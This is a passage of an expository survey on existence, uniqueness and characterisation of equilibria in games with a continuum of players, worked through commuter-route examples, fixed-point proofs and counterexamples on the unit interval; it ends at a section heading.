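# Existence, uniqueness and characterisation of mean-field equilibria in games with a continuum of heterogeneous players

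## What a game with a continuum of players is, and what counts as an equilibrium

A game with a continuum of players models a situation in which so many people or firms act at once that no single one affects the outcome, although together they determine it. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the distribution of actions over the whole population. In games that unfold over time, the distribution of states, such as positions or savings, may replace the distribution of actions. Game theorists call these games nonatomic, large or anonymous. Researchers in stochastic control, the mathematics of steering systems under random disturbances, usually call them mean-field games. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which almost every player does as well as possible, given the distribution that everybody's behaviour produces. The theory deals with whether an equilibrium exists,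 when there is only one, and how to describe the equilibria without solving each player's problem separately, even though players may differ in what they want and what they can do.

The standard example is commuting. Drivers head for the centre of a city every morning, and each has to pick a bridge. A driver cares how many others are on each bridge, not who they are. The example goes back to the mathematician David Schmeidler, who worked on a team advising on transport in Tel Aviv while he wrote his doctoral dissertation, "Games with a continuum of players" (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 1969). *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) tells this story and explains why commuters suit the theory. Equilibrium in a game played once requires players to guess correctly what others will do, which is a lot to assume. Commuters need to guess only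 the distribution of traffic, which is the same for all of them and changes little from day to day.

### Why a continuum

Suppose the old road into town is worth 0.4 to every driver, and a new bridge is worth 1 − s, where s is the share of drivers who use it. If there are only two drivers, one alone on the bridge gets 0.5, while two on the bridge get nothing. In equilibrium, one driver takes the bridge and the other takes the old road. The driver on the road would prefer to be alone on the bridge, but cannot gain by joining the other driver there, because that would raise s from 1/2 to 1. There are two such equilibria, depending on which driver takes the bridge. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) gives an extreme version in which there are as many players as actions and crowding is harmful enough that every way of giving each player a different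 action is an equilibrium.

With n drivers, each driver who joins a road adds 1/n to its share s. In a continuum, a single driver adds nothing to s, so no one avoids the better road out of concern that joining it would make it worse. Drivers switch roads until both are worth 0.4, which requires s = 0.6.

Robert Aumann made the general case for such models in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964), a few years before Schmeidler's dissertation. Economists had long assumed "perfect competition", in which no trader can influence prices, but had modelled it with finitely many traders, each of whom does have some influence. Aumann proposed treating traders like the points on a line, because changing an integrand at a single point does not change the integral. He compared this with fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a liquid as continuous although it consists of finitely many molecules.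 He also noted that where some participants are large, such as General Motors, a better model mixes a continuum with a few individually significant players.

### Measures, distributions and weak convergence

We need a *measure* to define shares of an infinite population. A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to groups of players so that the sizes of separate groups add up. For example, we can label the drivers with the numbers from 0 to 1 and define the size of an interval as its length. The drivers between 0.2 and 0.5 make up 30 per cent of the population, and any single driver has size zero. A set of players together with a measure is a *player space*. Most definitions below concern "almost every" player, meaning all players outside some group of size zero.

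A measure is *atomless* if every group of positive size can be split into smaller groups of positive size. Length on the unit interval has this property. If a haulage company controlled a fifth of all traffic and sent it over one road by a single decision, the company would be an atom, and its choice would move s by 0.2. As Aumann remarked, any atomless space would do as well as the unit interval in his markets, but in games with infinitely many actions the choice of player space matters.

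The *population distribution* is the probability measure that gives the share of players taking each action, or in each state. With two roads, it is described by one number, s. If drivers instead choose a departure time, it is a distribution over the hours of the morning.

Payoffs should not jump when the population distribution changes slightly, so we need to define what it means for distributions to be close. The usual choice is *weak convergence*, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function under a sequence of distributions converges to its average under the limit. If all drivers leave at 8:00 plus 1/n of an hour, then as n grows the distributions converge weakly to the one in which everybody leaves at exactly 8:00. Yet the share leaving at exactly 8:00 is zero for every n and one in the limit. A payoff that depends on this share therefore cannot be continuous in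 this sense, but a payoff that depends on average congestion around one's own departure time can be. With finitely many actions, weak convergence just means that each action's share converges, so payoffs that depend on exact shares can also be continuous.

### Two ways to write down the game

In Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, the players have names. Write A for the set of actions and λ for the measure on the player space. The game is a measurable function that gives each player i a payoff function u_i(a, ν), where a is the player's own action and ν the population distribution. A *strategy profile* is a measurable function f that gives each player an action. It produces a population distribution ν_f, under which the share of any set B of actions is the size of the group of players i with f(i) in B. The profile is an equilibrium if, for almost every player i,

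u_i(f(i), ν_f) ≥ u_i(a, ν_f) for every action a in A.

On the right-hand side, player i deviates to a but the population distribution stays at ν_f, whereas in a finite game the deviation would change the distribution.

Players' choices must form a measurable function because otherwise the group of drivers on the bridge might have no size. This requirement has a drawback, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley pointed out to Schmeidler in the early 1970s. Most conceivable patterns of choice on the unit interval are not measurable, and for those the payoffs are undefined. In addition, a measurable function on the interval is continuous outside an arbitrarily small set of players, so players with neighbouring labels tend to do nearly the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they decide independently. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues address these problems by giving every group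 of players a size. They then have to give up countable additivity (that the sizes of infinitely many separate groups in a sequence add up), and with it the guarantee that an exact equilibrium exists.

The second formulation drops the names. Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, restated the model in terms of distributions. A player's *characteristics* are everything that sets the player apart in the model, which here means the payoff function. The game is now a probability measure μ over characteristics: it records what share of the population has which payoff function. An *equilibrium distribution* is a joint distribution τ of characteristics and actions that satisfies two requirements. Its characteristics part must be μ. And, with τ_A for its action part, τ must put all its mass on pairs (u, a) such that

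u(a, τ_A) ≥ u(x, τ_A) for every action x in A.

*Large Distributional Games with Traits*, by Khan, Rath and colleagues, quotes Mas-Colell's view that fixing a particular function from players to payoffs in advance is "a sort of straightjacket". Without this restriction, the existence theorem is almost effortless to prove, but we can no longer say what individual players do, because a distribution gives only the proportion of players with given characteristics who choose each action.

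We can go from the first formulation, with named players, to the second by taking the joint distribution of payoff functions and actions under a given strategy profile. Khan, Rath and colleagues (2017), in *On the equivalence of large individualized and distributionalized games*, prove that this joint distribution is an equilibrium distribution exactly when the profile is an equilibrium. Going back is not always possible, because some equilibrium distributions do not come from any strategy profile on the original player space.

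### Optimality, consistency and a worked example

Both definitions combine two conditions. *Optimality* means that almost every player's action is a best response to a conjectured population distribution. *Consistency* means that these actions together produce that distribution. The *best-response map* takes each conjectured distribution to the distribution or distributions that optimal play against it can produce. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a distribution that can result from optimal play against itself.

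Suppose the drivers in the two-road example differ. A driver of type t gets t on the old road, whatever the traffic, and 1 − s on the bridge when a share s of drivers uses it. Let F(x) be the share of drivers whose type is at most x, and assume that F is continuous, so no single type has positive mass.

Conjecture some share s. Drivers with t below 1 − s then prefer the bridge and drivers with t above 1 − s prefer the old road. Drivers with t exactly equal to 1 − s are indifferent, but they form a group of size zero. Optimal play thus puts a share F(1 − s) on the bridge, and consistency requires this to be the share conjectured at the start:

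s = F(1 − s).

The equation has exactly one solution. The difference s − F(1 − s) is −F(1) ≤ 0 at s = 0 and 1 − F(0) ≥ 0 at s = 1. It is also continuous and strictly increasing in s, so it is zero at exactly one s in [0, 1]. If types are uniform between 0 and 1, then F(x) = x and the equation becomes s = 1 − s, which gives s = 1/2. Drivers with types below 1/2 take the bridge and get 1/2, while the others stay on the old road and get their own t. If instead F(x) = x² on the same interval, so that more drivers are fond of the old road, the equation becomes s = (1 − s)², and only about 38 per cent take the bridge.

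When many drivers share one type, the best-response map can have several values at a point. If every driver has type 0.4, as before, everybody takes the bridge when the conjectured share is below 0.6, and nobody does when it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 all drivers are indifferent, so any share from 0 to 1 is consistent with optimal play. That range includes 0.6, which is therefore still a fixed point. Existence proofs need methods that work for set-valued maps of this kind.

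Behaviour need not converge to a fixed point. With uniform types, the best-response map sends s to 1 − s. If 20 per cent of drivers use the bridge on Monday and each day everyone responds to the previous day's traffic, 80 per cent will use it on Tuesday, 20 per cent on Wednesday, and so on indefinitely. Regular daily traffic is therefore a good reason to expect equilibrium behaviour where traffic has already settled, but it does not explain how traffic settles.

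In games played over time, the same two conditions apply to states. Light and Weintraub (2020), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, describe the version common in economics. For example, firms invest in capacity, and the price depends on the industry's total capacity. Each firm chooses its investments to maximise expected discounted profit, assuming that the distribution of other firms' capacities stays fixed. In equilibrium, the resulting investments, which succeed or fail at random, reproduce that distribution from one period to the next, even though individual firms' capacities change. A *mean-field equilibrium* is a strategy and a population distribution (or a path of distributions, if it changes over time) such that the strategy is optimal given the distribution and also produces it.

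### Three senses of uniqueness

"The equilibrium is unique" can mean that the population distribution, the equilibrium distribution or the strategy profile is unique. In the two-road game with continuous F, all three are unique if we ignore differences on groups of size zero. After small changes to the example, some can be unique while others are not.

If every driver has type 1/2, the share on the bridge must be 1/2 in equilibrium, because otherwise everybody would prefer the same road. Any half of the drivers can take the bridge, so there are infinitely many equilibrium strategy profiles. But all the drivers have the same payoff function, so every such profile gives the same joint distribution of characteristics and actions, with half the mass on each road. The population distribution and the equilibrium distribution are therefore unique.

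If we multiply all of driver i's payoffs by the driver's label i, a number between 0 and 1, every driver has a different payoff function but the same preferences between the roads as before. Khan and colleagues study this game. The population distribution is still unique, because half the drivers take the bridge in every equilibrium. But the equilibrium in which drivers with labels below 1/2 take the bridge now has a different joint distribution from the one in which drivers with labels above 1/2 take it. Any weighted average of these two joint distributions is also an equilibrium distribution.

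Knowing the population distribution is enough for many purposes. It determines the best payoff each player can get against it, and in equilibrium almost every player gets that payoff. A planner can therefore use the distribution to work out how crowded the bridge will be and how well off each driver is, but needs more information to predict which drivers will be on the bridge.

Milchtaich studies games in which each player has finitely many actions and the payoff from an action falls strictly as more players choose it. Players may differ in how much crowding bothers them. He proves that the equilibrium population distribution and payoffs are always unique in these games, but that the full description of who does what is unique only *generically*. This means that uniqueness holds on a set of games that contains an intersection of countably many open dense sets, so games with several equilibria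 are exceptional in a topological sense. The two-road game is just outside this class because the old road's payoff is constant, but it shows what an exception looks like. When every driver has type 1/2, all drivers are indifferent in equilibrium, so any half of them can take the bridge. If the types are instead spread evenly over a narrow band around 1/2, half the drivers still take the bridge, but almost every driver has a strict preference, which determines which half it is.

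### Separate origins in economics and control

When Aumann wrote, only a handful of papers had used a continuum of players, among them John Milnor and Shapley's study of the power of players in cooperative games. Aumann proved that in a market with a continuum of traders, the allocations no coalition can improve upon by trading among themselves are exactly those that competitive prices bring about. This result is false for any finite number of traders. Schmeidler extended John Nash's existence theorem to noncooperative games with a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, an equilibrium exists in pure strategies (no player randomises). Mas-Colell's reformulation followed eleven years later. In 1988 Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal added time, in what they called anonymous sequential games, and proved existence when the population distribution evolves without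 randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, extended the theorem to shocks that hit the whole population.

Control theorists came to the subject from engineering problems such as power control in wireless networks. In a dynamic game with many agents, an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires each agent to know the states and parameters of all the others, which soon becomes unmanageable. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, borrowed an idea from statistical physics, where a large system of interacting particles can be described by a single typical particle whose motion depends on its own probability distribution. They replaced the particle with an agent who chooses a control. The agent solves an optimal control problem, taking the path of the population distribution as given, and this path must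 match the one that the optimally controlled agents generate. Their agents fall into finitely many classes with different dynamics, and each class has its own distribution. They noted that most of the economists' work on games with infinitely many players was static.

The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions took the name "mean field" from physics. In *Mean field games* (2007), they turned the equilibrium problem into systems of nonlinear differential equations and reported that these systems essentially have unique solutions in their examples from economics and finance. Their uniqueness proof needs a monotonicity condition on how payoffs respond to the distribution. Light and Weintraub point out that this condition does not hold in the models they study of competing firms and household saving.

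## Existence proofs for one-shot games

For the two-road game with a continuous distribution of types, finding where a continuous function crosses zero was enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. That argument works only if a single number describes the population distribution and the best-response map has one value at each point. For other games, the standard tool is Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps. As Debreu (1975) recounts, Kakutani reformulated a lemma from John von Neumann's model of economic growth, and Nash was the first to apply the result to a problem of social equilibrium.

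### The fixed-point theorem

Let Φ be a map that assigns to each point x of a set X a set Φ(x) of points in X. Suppose that

- X is nonempty, compact and convex,
- Φ(x) is nonempty and convex for every x, and
- Φ has a closed graph.

Then some point x* belongs to Φ(x*).

A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. In the spaces that matter here, a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The graph of Φ is closed if, whenever x_k converges to x and y_k converges to y, with y_k in Φ(x_k) for every k, the limit y is in Φ(x). Kakutani's version covers finite-dimensional spaces. In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended it to a large class of infinite-dimensional spaces, which are needed for distributions over infinitely many actions. If Φ has one value at each point, Schauder's theorem for continuous functions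 is enough.

The two-road game in which every driver has type 0.4 shows why the hypotheses matter. There Φ(s) is {1} for s below 0.6, {0} for s above 0.6, and the whole interval [0, 1] at the fixed point s = 0.6. If all drivers had to choose the same road, Φ(0.6) would be {0, 1}, which is not convex, and there would be no fixed point. If indifferent drivers always took the bridge, Φ(0.6) would be {1}, which is convex, but the graph of Φ would not be closed, because Φ(s) is {0} for s just above 0.6 and 0 is not in Φ(0.6). Again there would be no fixed point.

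Requiring X to be compact and convex rules out other cases with no fixed point. The interval [0, 1) is convex but not compact, and the map that sends s to (1 + s)/2 moves every point in it closer to 1. A circle is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it.

### Finitely many actions

Suppose there are n actions and each payoff u_i(a, ν) is continuous in the population distribution ν. The possible distributions are lists of n non-negative shares that sum to one. They form a simplex, which is compact and convex, so we only need to check the conditions on the best-response map.

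Fix a conjectured distribution ν. Each player has at least one best response, because there are finitely many actions. Now sort the players by their best responses: for each nonempty set S of actions, let I_S be the group of players whose best responses to ν are exactly the actions in S. These groups are measurable, because membership depends on finitely many comparisons between measurable payoffs. Since the player space is atomless, the players in I_S can divide themselves among the actions in S in any proportions, and however they do so, each of them plays a best response. The set of distributions that optimal play against ν can produce is therefore

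Φ(ν) = Σ_S λ(I_S) Δ(S),

where Δ(S) is the set of distributions with all their mass on S, and the sum of several sets consists of all sums that take one element from each. Each Δ(S) is nonempty, compact and convex, so Φ(ν) is too.

For example, suppose 30 per cent of drivers have type 0.2 (the value they put on the old road), 50 per cent have type 0.4 and 20 per cent have type 0.7. If a share s = 0.6 of drivers takes the bridge, the bridge is worth 0.4. Drivers of type 0.2 then take it, those of type 0.7 do not, and those of type 0.4 are indifferent. Optimal play can therefore put any share of drivers from 0.3 to 0.8 on the bridge, including 0.6, so there is an equilibrium in which three fifths of the indifferent drivers take it. If one haulage company controlled all the indifferent drivers and had to send them over the same road, the only possible shares would be 0.3 and 0.8.

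The general principle behind this step is a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940. Given finitely many atomless measures m_1, …, m_k on the same space, the vectors (m_1(E), …, m_k(E)), taken over all measurable sets E, form a compact convex set. If the j-th action is written as the vector with 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere, the integral of a strategy profile f over the players is its population distribution ν_f. The integral of the best-response sets is then Φ(ν), the collection of integrals of all measurable profiles that pick a best response for almost every player. Aumann extended Lyapunov's theorem to such integrals in 1965, showing that they are convex over any atomless space whether or not the individual sets are, so Φ(ν) is convex.

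Suppose two profiles f and g of best responses have integrals y and z, and we want to attain the point θy + (1 − θ)z between them. Lyapunov's theorem gives a group E of players over which the integral of f is θy and the integral of g is θz. If the players in E follow f and the others follow g, the integral of the combined profile is θy + (1 − θ)z. Every player still plays a single best response, so the continuum attains this average without the randomisation that one player would need.

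It remains to show that the graph of Φ is closed. Let ν_k converge to ν, and let y_k in Φ(ν_k) converge to y. If an action is strictly worse for player i than some other action against ν, then by continuity it is also worse against ν_k for all large k. From some k onwards, player i's best responses to ν_k are therefore among the best responses to ν. This threshold may differ between players, but the set of players who have not reached theirs shrinks to the empty set as k grows, so its measure tends to zero. Changing only these players' choices turns y_k into a distribution in Φ(ν), and the resulting distributions also converge to y. Since Φ(ν) is closed, it contains y.

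Kakutani's theorem gives a distribution ν* in Φ(ν*). By the definition of Φ, some strategy profile f has population distribution ν*, and almost every player in f plays a best response to ν*. So f is an equilibrium in pure strategies.

*A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Rath, 1992) gives a proof of this kind and extends it to actions in a compact subset of n-dimensional space when payoffs depend on the average action. For example, drivers might choose any speed between 0 and 100 and care only about their own speed and the average speed. Although there are infinitely many actions, the conjecture is still a single number, the average speed, and the set of possible averages is still convex by Aumann's theorem.

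*On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in large generalized games* (Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez, 2012) adds finitely many large players to the continuum. Each large player must have a convex action set and a payoff that is quasi-concave in the player's own action, which means that the actions at least as good as any given one form a convex set. The small players need not satisfy either condition. In the paper's application, the small players are consumers whose preferences may be non-convex, and the large players set prices for assets and goods to maximise the value of excess demand. This gives a competitive equilibrium in an economy with incomplete asset markets and limits on trade.

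### Schmeidler's two theorems

Schmeidler's proof for pure strategies takes more steps and begins with a theorem on mixed strategies. In this theorem, a player's payoff may depend on the whole strategy profile, including who does what. An equilibrium exists if payoffs are measurable across players and continuous in the profile, where two profiles count as close when average behaviour is close in every group of players. Under this notion of closeness, the mixed profiles form a compact convex set. A mixture of best responses is itself a best response, so the best-response map has convex values, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem applies.

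The other theorem states that an equilibrium in pure strategies exists if, in addition, payoffs depend on the profile only through its average over all players. The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium and removes the randomisation. For example, if each driver in a group uses the bridge with probability 0.6, we can send 60 per cent of the group over it for certain. The average does not change, so neither do the payoffs, and everyone still plays a best response. Aumann's theorem lets us do this for the whole population at once.

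Without the added assumption, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose driver i cares only about drivers with labels below i. Among those drivers, let d(i) be the size of the group on the bridge minus the size of the group on the old road, and let driver i get −d(i) on the bridge and d(i) on the old road. Suppose d were positive at some label, and take the last earlier label at which d was zero. All drivers between the two labels would strictly prefer the old road, so d would fall over that stretch and could not become positive. By the same reasoning d is never negative, so it is zero at every label. Almost every driver must then use each road with probability one half. No pure profile is an equilibrium, because d would rise or fall at rate one at almost every label and so could not stay at zero.

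In this example payoffs depend on averages over infinitely many groups, one for each i. If they depend only on averages over finitely many fixed groups, a pure equilibrium exists by the same argument as before. Nash's theorem for finite games follows as a special case. The proof replaces each of the n players with an interval of small players who share that player's payoff function and respond to the average behaviour in the other intervals. A pure equilibrium of this new game gives a mixed equilibrium of the finite game, in which each player chooses an action with probability equal to the share of that player's interval choosing it.

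Balder (1997), in *A unifying approach to existence of Nash equilibria*, generalised this two-stage method, which first proves that a mixed equilibrium exists and then looks for a pure profile that preserves whatever the players respond to. Balder's main theorem covers Mas-Colell's result directly and, after the second stage, yields Rath's extension of Schmeidler's pure-strategy theorem. It also relaxes continuity in a player's own action to upper semicontinuity, under which a payoff may jump up at a point but not down. A best response still exists on a compact set under this weaker condition.

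### Mas-Colell's proof

If the action set A is infinite and payoffs depend on the full population distribution, that distribution lies in an infinite-dimensional space. Lyapunov's theorem does not generally hold there, so the finite-action proof fails at the convexity step. Mas-Colell avoided this difficulty in *On a theorem of Schmeidler* by looking for a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions instead of a strategy profile.

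Let the action set A be a compact metric space, and let each payoff function be jointly continuous in the player's own action and the population distribution. Distance between payoff functions is measured by the sup norm. A game is a probability measure μ on the space of these functions. Let X be the set of joint distributions τ of payoff functions and actions whose marginal on payoff functions is μ.

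The set X is nonempty, because we can pair μ with any distribution of actions. It is convex, because averaging two joint distributions with characteristics part μ gives another. It is also compact. The distribution μ puts all but an arbitrarily small share of its mass on some compact set K of payoff functions. Every τ in X puts the same mass on K × A as μ puts on K, and K × A is compact too. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence in X therefore has a weakly convergent subsequence, and the limit still has characteristics part μ.

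For a conjectured τ, let B_τ be the set of pairs (u, a) such that a maximises u(·, τ_A), where τ_A is the action part of τ. Carmona (2005) notes in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell* that B_τ is closed when payoffs are continuous. Define Φ(τ) as the set of σ in X with σ(B_τ) = 1. Φ(τ) is nonempty because every continuous payoff function has a maximum on the compact set A, and we can choose the maximiser as a measurable function of u. It is also convex, because if σ and σ′ both put all their mass on B_τ, so does any weighted average of them.

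The closed graph follows from a short calculation. Let

r(u, a, ν) = max_x u(x, ν) − u(a, ν)

be what a player with payoff function u loses by choosing a instead of a best response to ν. This loss is never negative, and it is continuous in all three arguments. Suppose τ_k converges to τ, and σ_k in Φ(τ_k) converges to σ. Under σ_k, the average of min(r, 1), evaluated at the action part of τ_k, is zero for every k. Since min(r, 1) is bounded and continuous, these averages converge to its average under σ, evaluated at τ_A, which must therefore be zero as well. So σ puts all its mass on B_τ and belongs to Φ(τ).

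The Fan–Glicksberg theorem implies that some τ belongs to Φ(τ). The marginal of this τ on characteristics is μ, and all its mass lies on best responses to its own marginal on actions, so τ is by definition an equilibrium distribution.

The proof uses no player space. In the finite-action proof, convexity comes from dividing an atomless population into groups. Here it holds because a joint distribution can pair one payoff function with several actions, in any proportions, without specifying which player takes which action. The argument works even if μ puts all its mass on finitely many payoff functions.

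Khan and Sun (1987), in *On a Reformulation of Cournot-Nash Equilibria*, point out that actions need no linear structure either, because the proof averages distributions, not actions. They use this freedom to replace payoff functions with preference relations. Players may be unable to compare some pairs of actions, and the set of actions open to them may depend on the population distribution. An equilibrium distribution still exists if preferences are transitive and continuous. Without transitivity, Khan and Sun assume that preferences are convex, which requires actions that can be averaged.

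Carmona and Podczeck (2008), in *On the Existence of Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Large Games*, argue that there is no point in ranking Mas-Colell's theorem as more general than Schmeidler's pure-strategy theorem, because each follows from the other in a suitable formulation. To derive Mas-Colell's theorem from Schmeidler's, one restricts all players to a finite set of actions, finds a pure equilibrium, and repeats this with finite sets that approximate A more and more closely. The resulting joint distributions have a convergent subsequence, and the loss calculation above shows that its limit is an equilibrium distribution. Mas-Colell's theorem allows more actions, but its conclusion is weaker because it gives a joint distribution and no strategy profile.

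### When a hypothesis fails

If the action set is not compact, a player may have no best response. In an example of Carmona and Podczeck, actions are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and a player who chooses x gets x, whatever the others do. No equilibrium exists because some larger action is always better, although everyone can get within ε of 1 by choosing 1 − ε. They also report that if every game with bounded continuous payoffs on an action set has an equilibrium distribution, then that set is compact. Some games on non-compact sets still have equilibria. For example, if the actions are all the real numbers and each player only wants to be close to a favourite number, each player chooses that number.

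A jump in payoffs as the population distribution changes can also rule out an equilibrium. Let the old road be worth 0.4, and let the bridge be worth 1 if the share s of drivers using it is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Everyone wants the bridge when s is at most 1/2 and nobody does when s is larger, so no share is consistent with optimal play. The graph of the best-response map is not closed at s = 1/2. Compactness is not the problem, since each driver has a best response to every s.

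The closed-graph step also uses countable additivity to infer that a group's size tends to zero as the group shrinks to nothing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an example, based on work by Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun, in which this inference fails. The players are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the size of a group is its long-run share of the numbers, so every finite group has size zero. In the two-road game, driver t gets 1/t − s on the bridge and s − 1/t on the old road, where s is the share of drivers on the bridge. If s is positive, every driver with t above 1/s prefers the old road. Only a finite group is left to use the bridge, so s would have to be zero. But if s is zero, every driver prefers the bridge, so s would have to be one. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

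As s falls towards zero, the set of drivers with t above 1/s shrinks to the empty set, but its measure stays at 1. Approximate equilibria still exist, because if everyone takes the old road, driver t would gain 2/t by switching, which is below any given ε for all but finitely many drivers. Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun proved that every game on a given player space has an equilibrium if and only if the space's measure is countably additive.

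### Number, computation and names

A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one equilibrium exists, but it does not limit how many there are. Suppose the bridge is replaced by a bus line that runs more often as more people use it. The bus is worth s when a share s of commuters takes it, and the old road is worth 0.4. This game satisfies every hypothesis of the finite-action proof and has three equilibrium distributions, with s equal to 0, 0.4 and 1. Milchtaich's crowding games with continuous payoffs also satisfy these hypotheses, but their equilibrium population distribution is unique. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how payoffs respond to the distribution, which continuity does not determine.

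The proofs don't give a practical way to find an equilibrium either. Border, in *Fixed point theory*, starts from a counting argument. If a simplex is cut into small cells whose corners are labelled according to certain rules, the number of cells whose corners carry all the labels is odd, so there is at least one. Kakutani's theorem follows by taking ever finer subdivisions and a convergent subsequence of such cells. Any one subdivision yields only an approximate fixed point, and compactness gives no bound on how far it is from an exact one.

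Mas-Colell's theorem also leaves open whether named players can carry out the equilibrium distribution. Khan and colleagues show that they sometimes cannot, even with two actions. In their game, described earlier, driver i's payoffs are i times a common payoff function. One equilibrium distribution puts drivers with low labels on the bridge, and another puts those with high labels there. The equal-weight average of the two splits the mass at each payoff function evenly between the roads. Each payoff function belongs to exactly one driver, who would therefore have to be on both roads at once.

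In this example the average at least has the same population distribution as a real strategy profile. Carmona proves that this always holds on the unit interval if there are countably many actions or countably many payoff functions. With countably many payoff functions, players can reproduce the entire joint distribution, because each payoff function, apart from those held by a negligible set of players, is shared by a group of positive size that can split between actions. If there are uncountably many actions and uncountably many payoff functions, an equilibrium strategy profile may not exist. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1994) gives a counterexample.

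## Counterexamples on the unit interval, and which player spaces avoid them

When players are indexed by the unit interval, a measurable assignment of actions to players cannot always produce a given equilibrium distribution, because no measurable set of players makes up exactly half of every subinterval. This failure can occur even in a game with no strategic interaction.

### A street with two good addresses

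He, Sun and Sun (2017), in *Modeling infinitely many agents*, take the numbers from 0 to 1 as players, with length as the measure, and the numbers from −1 to 1 as actions. Whatever the others do, player i gets

−(a + i)²(a − i)²

from action a. This is zero at a = i and at a = −i, and negative everywhere else. We can picture a street with a station at 0. Player i wants to live at distance i from the station and does not care on which side.

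Any measurable profile in which almost every player i chooses i or −i is an equilibrium. Suppose such a profile spreads the population uniformly over the street [−1, 1], and let C be the set of players who choose the positive side. For any 0 ≤ x < y ≤ 1, a share (y − x)/2 of the population then lives between x and y. These players are the members of C with labels between x and y, so C must contain exactly half of every subinterval of [0, 1].

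No measurable set does this. By Lebesgue's density theorem, the share of a small interval that belongs to a measurable set tends to one as the interval shrinks around almost any point in the set, and to zero around almost any point outside it. The share therefore cannot stay at one half. A shorter proof comes from He and colleagues. The share of players whose action lies in C is λ(C), but the uniform distribution gives C only the mass λ(C)/2, so λ(C) = 0. By the same reasoning, the set of players on the negative side also has measure zero, so the two sets together cannot account for all the players.

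If the players switch sides at every thousandth of the interval, the population distribution is almost uniform, and finer patterns bring it as close to uniform as we like. But these patterns do not converge to a strategy profile.

### What goes wrong as a result

The distribution of characteristics no longer determines the equilibria. Let player i in a second game have the payoff function that belonged to player 2i if i is below 1/2, or to player 2i − 1 otherwise. Players i and i + 1/2 then have the same payoff function, but the share of players with payoff functions in any given set is unchanged. In this doubled game, the players below 1/2 can take the positive side and the others the negative side, which makes the population distribution exactly uniform. He and colleagues point out that in any equilibrium with this distribution, almost every pair of players with the same payoff function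 must take opposite sides. The original game has no such pairs because each player's payoff function is different.

A mixed equilibrium also cannot always be replaced by a pure one. If every player i in the original game chooses i or −i with equal probability, the average of their mixed strategies is uniform, and the profile is a mixed equilibrium. When payoffs depend only on an average action, Schmeidler's method replaces such a profile with a pure one that has the same average. That method fails here because no pure profile of best responses reproduces the whole distribution.

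Finally, equilibria of finite games can converge to something that is not an equilibrium of the limit game. Suppose there are 2k players and player j has the payoff function with label j/(2k). For every k, it is an exact equilibrium for even-numbered players to choose the positive side and odd-numbered players the negative side. As k grows, the distributions of payoff functions converge weakly to that of the original game, and the distributions of actions converge weakly to the uniform distribution, which no equilibrium profile of that game produces. This is awkward because the continuum is meant to idealise large finite populations.

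### Games with no pure equilibrium

The street game itself has plenty of equilibria, for example the one in which everybody chooses the positive side. To rule them all out, we can add a small term to the payoffs that makes players prefer one side whenever the population distribution is not uniform. Let δ(ν) be the largest gap, over all points x on the street, between the share of the population at or below x and the share (1 + x)/2 that the uniform distribution would put there. Let player i's payoff be

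u_i(a, ν) = −| |a| − i | + (δ/4) sin(πa/δ), where δ = δ(ν),

and let the second term be zero when δ = 0. This payoff is jointly continuous in the action and the population distribution, because δ(ν) is continuous under weak convergence and the second term is never larger than δ/4.

Suppose δ is positive. Moving away from distance i lowers player i's payoff by one unit per unit of distance, while the sine term can add at most π/4 per unit, so the player still chooses i or −i. The sine term makes players with labels between 0 and δ strictly prefer the positive side, those between δ and 2δ the negative side, and so on in alternation. Because these intervals have length δ, the resulting population distribution differs from the uniform one by at most δ/2. A conjectured gap of δ therefore leads to a gap of at most δ/2, so no positive δ is consistent. If δ = 0, the population distribution is uniform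 and everyone is indifferent between the two sides, but then the players choosing the positive side would have to form a measurable set containing half of every subinterval, which is impossible, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

The game still has a mixed equilibrium, in which every player tosses a fair coin. More generally, as *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024) notes, randomised equilibria always exist in large games, while pure equilibria need extra conditions. This game also has approximate pure equilibria. If the players alternate sides over short intervals, δ is small, and nobody can gain more than δ/2 by switching sides.

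Rath, Sun and Yamashige (1995), in *The Nonexistence of Symmetrical Equilibria in Anonymous Games with Compact Action Spaces*, gave an example of a game on the unit interval without a pure equilibrium. Khan and colleagues also gave one. In 1999 Khan and Sun constructed two games with the same distribution of characteristics, only one of which has an equilibrium. Doubling the game above, as we did the street game, gives such a pair. Each player then has a partner who takes the opposite side, so δ is zero and no player wants to deviate.

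A game with only two actions can lack a pure equilibrium if players also care who does what. In Schmeidler's example, each driver avoids the road that most drivers with lower labels take. Khan, Rath and colleagues, in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, study a similar game in which each player goes against the majority of younger players. They treat age as a *trait*, an observable feature such as income or the weight of a vehicle, and let payoffs depend on the joint distribution of traits and actions. With finitely many such players, an exact pure equilibrium is easy to find. The youngest picks either action, the next youngest picks the other, the third faces a tie and may pick either, the fourth evens out the numbers, and so on. In the continuum, this alternation would have to split every age interval in half.

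### When joint distributions come from profiles

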